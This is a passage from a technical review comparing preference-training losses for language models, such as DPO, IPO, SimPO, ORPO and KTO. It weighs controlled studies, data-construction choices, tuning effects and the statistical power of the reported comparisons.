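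The importance of fresh samples explains one of Swamy and colleagues' own results better than the ease of checking answers does. They replaced the original pairs with answers from the SFT model, labelled by GPT-4o. Online training from the SFT model then did only about as well as offline DPO. Online training still used a separately learned judge, so the ease of checking should have given it an advantage. If the advantage comes from on-policy data, a tie makes sense, because both methods now learned from the SFT model's own answers. A further online round, starting from the DPO policy, improved the results, as both explanations predict.

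Two results from the other groups support this. Tang and colleagues trained a policy on shuffled pairs labeled by a separate preference model, and it still fell short of online training. Tajwar and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and changed only the age of the samples, and the results changed. The online advantage may require a good preference or reward model, but such a model seems to help most when it scores the policy's current answers.

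### Building better pairs

Developers who can't train online can still choose their pairs, most obviously by using better chosen answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* tests this on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT. The experimenters replaced the chosen answers in UltraFeedback with the best of several samples from the model, as scored by a reward model. DPO on the improved pairs beat DPO on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons. A second round, with new samples from the improved model, beat the original DPO model in 58.6%. These results don't isolate the effect of quality, because the new chosen answers were also closer to the policy's own writing and the second round added training.

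Tang and colleagues separated the two more cleanly. They built pairs from the SFT model, an online policy after 800 steps and the same policy after 4,000 steps. When both answers came from the 4,000-step policy, their quality was high, but an offline policy trained on them was only slightly better than the SFT model and much worse than the 4,000-step policy. Pairing the 4,000-step policy's answers with those of the 800-step policy widened the gap in quality but didn't help. Offline training started from the SFT model, and it worked better when at least one answer came from that model. The original dataset was also hard to beat, probably because the SFT model had learned to imitate both answers in each of the dataset's pairs.

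These results and Guo and colleagues' experiments count against choosing pairs only for a wide gap. Guo and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to select half of the prompts in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Training on the prompts with the largest reward gaps gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.7%, compared with 35.1% for those with the highest preference variance and 35.0% for those with the lowest. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the figures were 33.7%, 35.8% and 34.9%. The prompts with the largest gaps gave the lowest win rate both times, though the differences are small.

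Pairs of weak answers can be useful because a margin loss trains the model on the difference between two answers, not just on the better one. Song and colleagues describe a model with three equally likely answers, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the first answer is the best, but the training data include only a comparison of the other two, which the middle one wins. Training then moves the model's weights in the direction (1, −1), and a step of exactly (1, −1) changes the probabilities to 67%, 24% and 9%. The chosen answer becomes less likely, but the best answer becomes more likely even though it was not in the data. This works because quality keeps increasing past the chosen answer in the direction away from the rejected one, and the same shift in probability would do harm if it didn't.

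The same reasoning may apply to OLMo 3's pairs of answers from a large and a small Qwen model. These pairs give a consistent direction even if the policy already writes better than both models. But they are off-policy, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this makes the direction less reliable.

### When a loss suits the data

A loss can look better than another because it suits the dataset in the experiment. For example, Tang and colleagues repeated their tests with a loss that only imitates the better answer in each pair. With this loss, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage could explain the online advantage, although it could not for IPO. On Chatbot Arena, offline imitation matched or slightly beat online imitation. The explanation that seems right therefore depends on the loss.

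The position of the best answers can also change how losses compare. In Tajwar and colleagues' length tasks, DPO and imitation did equally well when the target was 203 tokens, but DPO did much better when short answers were preferred.

How different the two answers are can affect whether a loss that protects the chosen answer from displacement seems necessary. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, with both answers in each pair from the same model, DPO made the chosen answers less likely. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, where the answers came from models of different ability, DPO made the chosen answers more likely. They attribute the difference to the more distinct answers and the larger model, but the experiment changed both at once.

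Nishimori and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss does better than DPO when labels are noisy. Length normalisation has an advantage on datasets with longer chosen answers. The mix of sampled answers can also affect which loss does better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding many poor answers leaves DPO's optimum unchanged but weakens IPO's preference between the good ones, as in the example of the two good answers. An experimenter comparing the two losses on such data could mistake this effect of the sample for a weakness of IPO's squared curve.

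## Controlled comparisons: how much the choice of loss matters

Gorbatovski and colleagues came closest to comparing preference losses on equal terms. They used the same SFT stage for all eight losses and searched over beta and learning rate separately for each. Li compared 20 losses with repeated runs but did hardly any tuning. The two studies disagree sharply about some losses, most of all SimPO.

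### Eight losses after the same SFT stage

Four of the eight losses are pairwise, which means that they depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. These are DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. The other four are pointwise and push each answer's score separately. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ as the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, three of the pointwise losses are

$$L_{\text{APO-Zero}} = -\sigma(\beta r_w) + \sigma(\beta r_l)$$

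$$L_{\text{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(\beta r_w) - \tfrac12 \log\sigma(-\beta r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta r_l)$$

$$L_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) + \Big(r_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(r_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

APO-Zero comes from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) limits how far the chosen answer's probability rises, because the sum of its two terms for that answer is lowest when $\beta r_w$ is log 2, or about 0.69. Cal-DPO (Calibrated DPO) adds squared terms that pull the two log-ratios towards fixed targets. ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) is a pointwise loss that uses the same log-odds score as ORPO but classifies each answer as good or bad instead of comparing the two.

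ORPO and ASFT both originally included an imitation term. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved this term into a separate SFT stage and added a beta parameter to both losses. Starting from the same SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 13.4% with the imitation term and 24.1% without it, compared with 23.4% for DPO. ORPO's poor chat results in earlier comparisons therefore seem to come mostly from the imitation term rather than from how it compares answers.

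Tuning beta mattered even more on one task, summarizing Reddit posts, where it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. After tuning, the win rates of all eight losses were within 5.4 points of each other.

In the main experiments, the researchers tried at least six values of beta and usually three or four learning rates for each loss. The table shows the best result for each loss. The summarization figures are win rates judged by GPT-4o, the chat figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the mathematics figures are average accuracies on six benchmarks.

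| Loss | Kind | Summaries, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
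| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

Every loss produced most of the benefit of preference training. The worst loss achieved 91% of the largest gain over SFT on summaries, 77% on mathematics and 59% in chat with the 8-billion-parameter model. On summaries, the standard error of each win rate is a little over one point, so only ASFT differs clearly from the other losses.

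In chat with the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss. The same was true for raw win rates and on two other chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Only one of the 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four puts the best four in the pairwise group, so a permutation test gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest possible with groups of this size. The pattern recurred on Mistral 7B, though with narrower gaps on AlpacaEval 2. There, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 23.1% and Cal-DPO's was 22.5%.

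The permutation test can't show that pairing is the cause, because the two groups could differ in some other way. Comparisons that keep the score the same and change only how it enters the loss are more convincing. In one such comparison, ORPO led ASFT by 7.4 points in chat. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise losses from AlphaPO's reward. On mathematics, with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the pairwise version led by only 0.2 points.

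The search over learning rates leaves some doubt about the size of the gap. With Llama 8B, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate tried, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest. Mahadik and colleagues advise extending a search when the best setting lies at its edge, because a better one may lie outside it. But a single lucky setting doesn't explain the result, since the three best settings of every pairwise loss averaged at least 25.7%, while those of the pointwise losses averaged at most 22.8%.

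The choice of score had no consistent effect. Losses with a reference model were less likely to deteriorate at poor settings, but their best results were no better than those of SimPO and ORPO.

### Why pointwise losses might do worse

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to the average score of the answers to each prompt. Adding the same amount to both scores in a pair changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Suppose the chosen answer has a scaled score of 3 and the rejected answer has a score of 1, so the model already ranks the pair correctly:

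| Loss | Push on chosen answer's score | Push on rejected answer's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Pointwise logistic | +0.05 | −0.73 | −0.68 |

The pointwise update mainly lowers the scores for this prompt as a whole. If a model has limited capacity, using some of it for such shifts leaves less for learning to rank harder pairs. The two kinds of loss should therefore perform differently only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has enough capacity for both jobs on easy tasks and too little for either on very hard ones.

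The researchers tested this explanation with a toy task in which a small network scored pairs of numbers. The larger number always won, and the researchers added 0.9 to both numbers for half of the prompts. Over 1,000 runs, pairwise losses ranked more pairs correctly than pointwise losses at intermediate network sizes, but the gap closed for larger networks and did not appear when nothing was added. The pointwise losses also removed more of the difference in average score between prompts. On real data, this difference was smaller after pointwise training for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

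But the design of the toy task favours pairwise losses. The network receives each answer, which is a number, as an input, so it can rank every pair correctly by returning that number and ignoring the prompt. A pointwise loss also requires good answers to score above zero and bad ones below it, so the network has to use the prompt. For example, 0.45 can be the better answer to an ordinary prompt, but it can only be the worse answer to a prompt with the added 0.9.

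In language models, the log-ratio of every answer is zero at the start of training, so losses based on log-ratios have no initial difference between prompts to remove. ASFT's log-odds vary between prompts from the start. This could explain why ASFT did worse than the other three pointwise losses in chat, though the losses also differ in other ways.

The explanation based on task difficulty also needs a separate test. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe the summary task as easy for the 3-billion-parameter model, and the chat task as hard for that model and intermediate for the larger ones. Without a measure of difficulty independent of the results, this explanation could fit almost any pattern of gaps.

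A simpler possibility is that pointwise losses need a sensible zero point. AlphaPO's reward is always negative when $\alpha$ is positive, so the pointwise version trains good answers to score above a threshold they can't reach. A baseline for each prompt would solve this problem. As the derivation of BCO showed, subtracting the average of a pair's two rewards turns pointwise cross-entropy into a form of DPO. KTO and BCO each use one baseline for many prompts, which removes a shift common to all prompts but not the differences between them. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested neither loss, so their results don't show how much a shared baseline helps.

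Cal-DPO offers a cleaner way to test the explanation, because its squared terms separate into a pairwise part and a part that depends on the sum of the log-ratios:

$$\Big(r_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(r_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 = \frac12\Big(m - \frac1\beta\Big)^2 + \frac12\,(r_w + r_l)^2$$

The first term on the right is a squared loss on the margin, as in IPO. The second is the only part of Cal-DPO that isn't pairwise. An experimenter could multiply this second term by a weight, lower the weight from one to zero, and retune the other settings at each value. If pressure on the total score causes the gap, performance should improve as the weight falls. This term also resists likelihood displacement, because it grows when both answers become less likely. The experiment would therefore also show whether that protection lowers performance.

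### APO-Zero and the S-shaped curve

APO-Zero is a special case of KTO. With a baseline of zero and equal weights, KTO's loss is $1 - \sigma(\beta r_w)$ for the good answer and $1 - \sigma(-\beta r_l)$ for the bad one. Since $1 - \sigma(-t) = \sigma(t)$, the sum for a pair is

$$1 - \sigma(\beta r_w) + \sigma(\beta r_l) = 1 + L_{\text{APO-Zero}}$$

The constant doesn't affect training, so the two losses produce the same model from the same pairs and settings. APO-Zero's ranking therefore shows how well the S-shape works without KTO's baseline.

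The S-shape gave no clear advantage. In chat with Llama 8B, APO-Zero's length-controlled win rate was 23.2%, the same as NCA's, which uses the concave function $\log\sigma$. APO-Zero scored higher on Arena-Hard (17.3% against 15.1%), but the confidence intervals overlap. On mathematics with Qwen 14B, both losses averaged 30.8%. DPO scored higher than APO-Zero in all three comparisons.

This conflicts with the ablations by Ethayarajh and colleagues, in which KTO with a zero baseline beat DPO on both GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback in one experiment, but every pairwise loss beat APO-Zero in chat. Tuning is a likely reason for the difference, since their best beta for DPO on Mistral was 0.005, a twentieth of the usual 0.1. The S-shape may still help when many labels are wrong, as in the experiments by Nishimori and colleagues. They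 applied it to the margin, so their loss was still pairwise.

The ranking also counts against the idea that human-aware losses do better. At 8 billion parameters, ORPO and ASFT, which don't use a reference model, had the best and worst chat results. The losses that compare the policy with a reference model (APO-Zero, NCA, DPO and IPO) fell in between.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* gives a different reason for using APO-Zero. A preference label shows which answer is better, but not whether that answer is better than what the model would write itself. The paper estimates that about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so making those answers more likely could harm that model. APO-Zero explicitly raises the chosen answer's probability, while a related loss, APO-down, lowers it and lowers the rejected answer's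 further. By this reasoning, APO-Zero should suit a model that is worse than its training data. In the paper's experiments, one of the two APO losses came first on each of four datasets, ahead of DPO and KTO. Gorbatovski and colleagues started from weaker models that had been through only SFT, which should have suited APO-Zero better, but it still trailed DPO in chat.

### Twenty variants of DPO

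Li trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes in about 240 runs. The preference data came from the models' own solutions to GSM8K's training problems, and most evaluations used GSM8K's test problems. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 other losses, using five random seeds for each. None of the others was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that work on new preference losses yields negligible gains.

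#### What five runs can detect

The lack of significant winners is weak evidence against real differences between the losses, because the test could detect only very large effects. Testing 19 losses at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive, so Li divided the threshold by 19, to 0.26%. This correction is legitimate, but it makes real differences much harder to find.

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size. Li states that five seeds give 80% power for differences of 0.8 standard deviations. At the corrected threshold, the power for a difference of that size is about 2%. A two-sample t-test with five runs per loss has 8 degrees of freedom, so the observed difference must exceed about 4.3 standard errors to be significant. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 3.4 standard deviations. DPO's scores had a standard deviation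 of 2.3 points, so another loss with the same variability would need a true advantage of nearly 8 points. Detecting an advantage of one point with 80% power would take about 150 runs of each loss.

ORPO scored 53.9% and DPO 49.8%, a difference of 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013. The 95% confidence interval, before any correction for multiple tests, runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Even if ORPO's true advantage were 4.1 points, the test would detect it less than half the time.

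Testing each loss separately can also miss a pattern across several losses. The two highest scores came from ORPO and DPO-Positive, at 53.9% and 53.6%. Both add a term that pushes up the probability of the chosen answer. Cal-DPO, which pulls the chosen answer's log-ratio towards a positive target, was fifth at 52.2%. SFT on correct solutions also worked well at this size, scoring 54.4% in a separate set of runs. These results suggest that keeping the chosen answer's probability from falling helps on mathematics problems with one correct result, which is consistent with the evidence on likelihood displacement. Li found no pattern by type of loss, but grouped ORPO with SimPO because neither uses a reference model. The pattern would have to be tested in a new experiment, since it was found in these same scores.

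The true variation between runs is also uncertain. Li found that a software error had made runs with different seeds use the data in the same order, and corrected it in later runs. According to an appendix, the runs with all five seeds ended training with the same loss value for 12 of the 20 losses. Yet all 20 losses have a nonzero standard deviation in accuracy, which is hard to explain if the runs were identical.

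#### SimPO's settings

SimPO's score of 38.2% reflects its settings at least as much as its design. Li used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a target margin $\gamma$ of 0.5, which put SimPO's target gap in average log-probability per token, $\gamma/\beta$, at 5 nats. To meet that target, a typical token of the chosen answer would have to be about 148 times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one. At the ratio of 0.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend, it would have to be only 1.65 times as likely.

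The settings also keep the loss from easing off on pairs that the model already ranks well. The table shows the weight on the gradient, leaving out the factor of beta:

| Gap in average log-probability per token | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta 0.1, margin 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Beta 2, margin 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

With Li's settings, an easy pair gets almost as much weight as an undecided one, so the model keeps lowering the rejected answer's probability long after it has learned the ranking. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on larger Qwen2.5 models, the best beta was 20, which was the highest they tried and 200 times Li's. With the 14-billion-parameter model, SimPO then scored 85.9% on GSM8K, close to DPO's 87.3%. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's beta and margin are hard to set in general and proposes replacing both with a single threshold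 derived from the initial reward gaps.

Li defends fixed settings as realistic because many developers don't tune, and doubts that tuning would change the overall result. The first point is reasonable for a developer choosing a loss to use without tuning, but results at untuned settings can't show that the loss itself is worse.

#### Rankings at different sizes

SimPO was the worst loss at the smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. Strict scoring requires the final answer in a set format, while flexible scoring allows the number to appear elsewhere in the text.

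| Training | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO's lead at 7 billion parameters disappears with flexible scoring, which puts DPO first and SimPO just above SFT. Li acknowledges that format contributes to the reversal, and suggests that losses without a reference model teach formatting better. With strict scoring, SimPO leads DPO by only 2 points, and each score on the 1,319-problem test has a standard error of about one point. Li didn't repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs after correcting the seeds, so agreement between seeds adds no evidence for SimPO's lead.

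The 3-billion-parameter model's results mostly measure format. Before preference training, the model scored 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with flexible scoring. SFT, DPO and SimPO all lowered its flexible score to between 41% and 44%.

#### Results on other tasks

At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five training methods (SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and a form of GRPO) spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. With 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the changes in rank there are not meaningful.

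The spread may be small because training on GSM8K hardly affected performance on other tasks, whichever loss was used. Every trained model's average on three general reasoning benchmarks was within 0.3 points of the untrained model's.

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on a wider range of mathematics problems and did find differences on competition problems. On MATH500, a 500-problem version of the test, the SFT version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 40.1%. After preference training, it scored 54.2% to 55.0% with the four main pairwise losses and 50.3% to 51.2% with the four pointwise ones.

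### Reinforcement learning, reward models and data

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms, including preference losses and reinforcement learning methods. They did more than 3,500 training runs with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, trying three values of each of three settings for each algorithm. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared the trained models' answers with the SFT model's on 200 prompts.

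| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, online | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of PPO, raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. It did about as well as DPO here, and PPO did worse than both. However, Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO, which collected new preferences during training, so the table doesn't show that DPO on a fixed dataset would match reinforcement learning.

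The figures are also noisy, because with 200 prompts the difference between two win rates has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, a model whose answers were always better would win only 70% of comparisons, and the differences between methods would shrink to 40% of their true size. DPO's 12-point lead over KTO on summaries could therefore reflect a much larger difference in quality, but it is only about two and a half standard errors.

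IPO may have done poorly on dialogue because of the settings chosen for it. The researchers first selected runs by reward and by word overlap with reference texts, and they warn that some models got high rewards by repeating the same output. The IPO run selected for dialogue used ten times DPO's learning rate. The shape of IPO's loss can hardly explain the whole result, since IPO matched DPO on summaries.

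Two studies from 2024 had instead found that PPO did better than DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that PPO beat DPO on dialogue and programming tasks once they had improved details such as the batch size. Ivison, Wang and colleagues, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, also found an advantage for PPO, of up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. In the same study, better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, while a larger reward model improved mathematics by up to 5% but made little difference elsewhere.

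More recent work also suggests that the data matters. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) keeps the training method fixed at DPO and varies the dataset. A small mixture of pairs, selected by reward and quality, outperformed larger individual datasets. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* compares four datasets with the same 32,000 prompts. The best results came from the dataset in which GPT-4 Turbo made small improvements to the model's own answers, so the two answers in each pair had few irrelevant differences. The paper attributes most of the improvement to this close contrast.

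Such comparisons don't measure fixed contributions from data and algorithm, because the size of each effect depends on which options the experiment compares. Li ranks model size first, with an effect of about 50 points, and the loss function last, with about one point. But the 50-point figure comes from comparing models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, which already differed by 56 points before preference training. The one-point figure leaves out SimPO's 11.5-point deficit and ORPO's 4.1-point gain. A study with closer model sizes and worse-performing loss functions could reverse the order.

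### Why the comparisons disagree

The studies agree most clearly that pairwise losses perform similarly when their settings are suitable. In the chat experiment with Llama 8B, the best results of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO were within 1.5 points of one another, with standard errors of about 0.8. This matches Tang and colleagues' earlier finding that losses with different curves reach similar peak performance at different values of beta. Large gaps between these losses appear mainly where the settings are poor, as with SimPO in Li's experiments and possibly IPO in Spangher and colleagues'.

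Evidence for the advantage of pairwise losses is less consistent. In Li's 1.5-billion-parameter runs, Cal-DPO scored 52.2% and KTO 50.5%, both slightly above DPO's 49.8%. Spangher and colleagues found that KTO performed worse than DPO on dialogue but better than IPO and SLiC. Neither result refutes the pairwise advantage. In the controlled comparison, the average gap on mathematics was only 1.5 points with the 14-billion-parameter model, which is too small to detect with Li's five runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues also limit their claim to fixed datasets, so it may not hold for the online training that Spangher and colleagues used.

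Using the same settings at every model size can make rankings reverse even if the losses are equally good at each size. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the DPO setting with the best overall score on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was the worst of the nine they compared on the 4-billion-parameter model. Li kept beta and the learning rate the same from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the reversal between SimPO and the other losses could come from settings that suited different losses at different sizes.

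Tuning every loss separately at the target model size takes a lot of compute, and Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days for their experiments. In experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the ranking of DPO settings after about 30% of training had a correlation of between 0.63 and 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size. An experimenter could therefore save compute by using short runs to discard poor settings for each loss, then use the compute saved for repeated full runs of the best ones.
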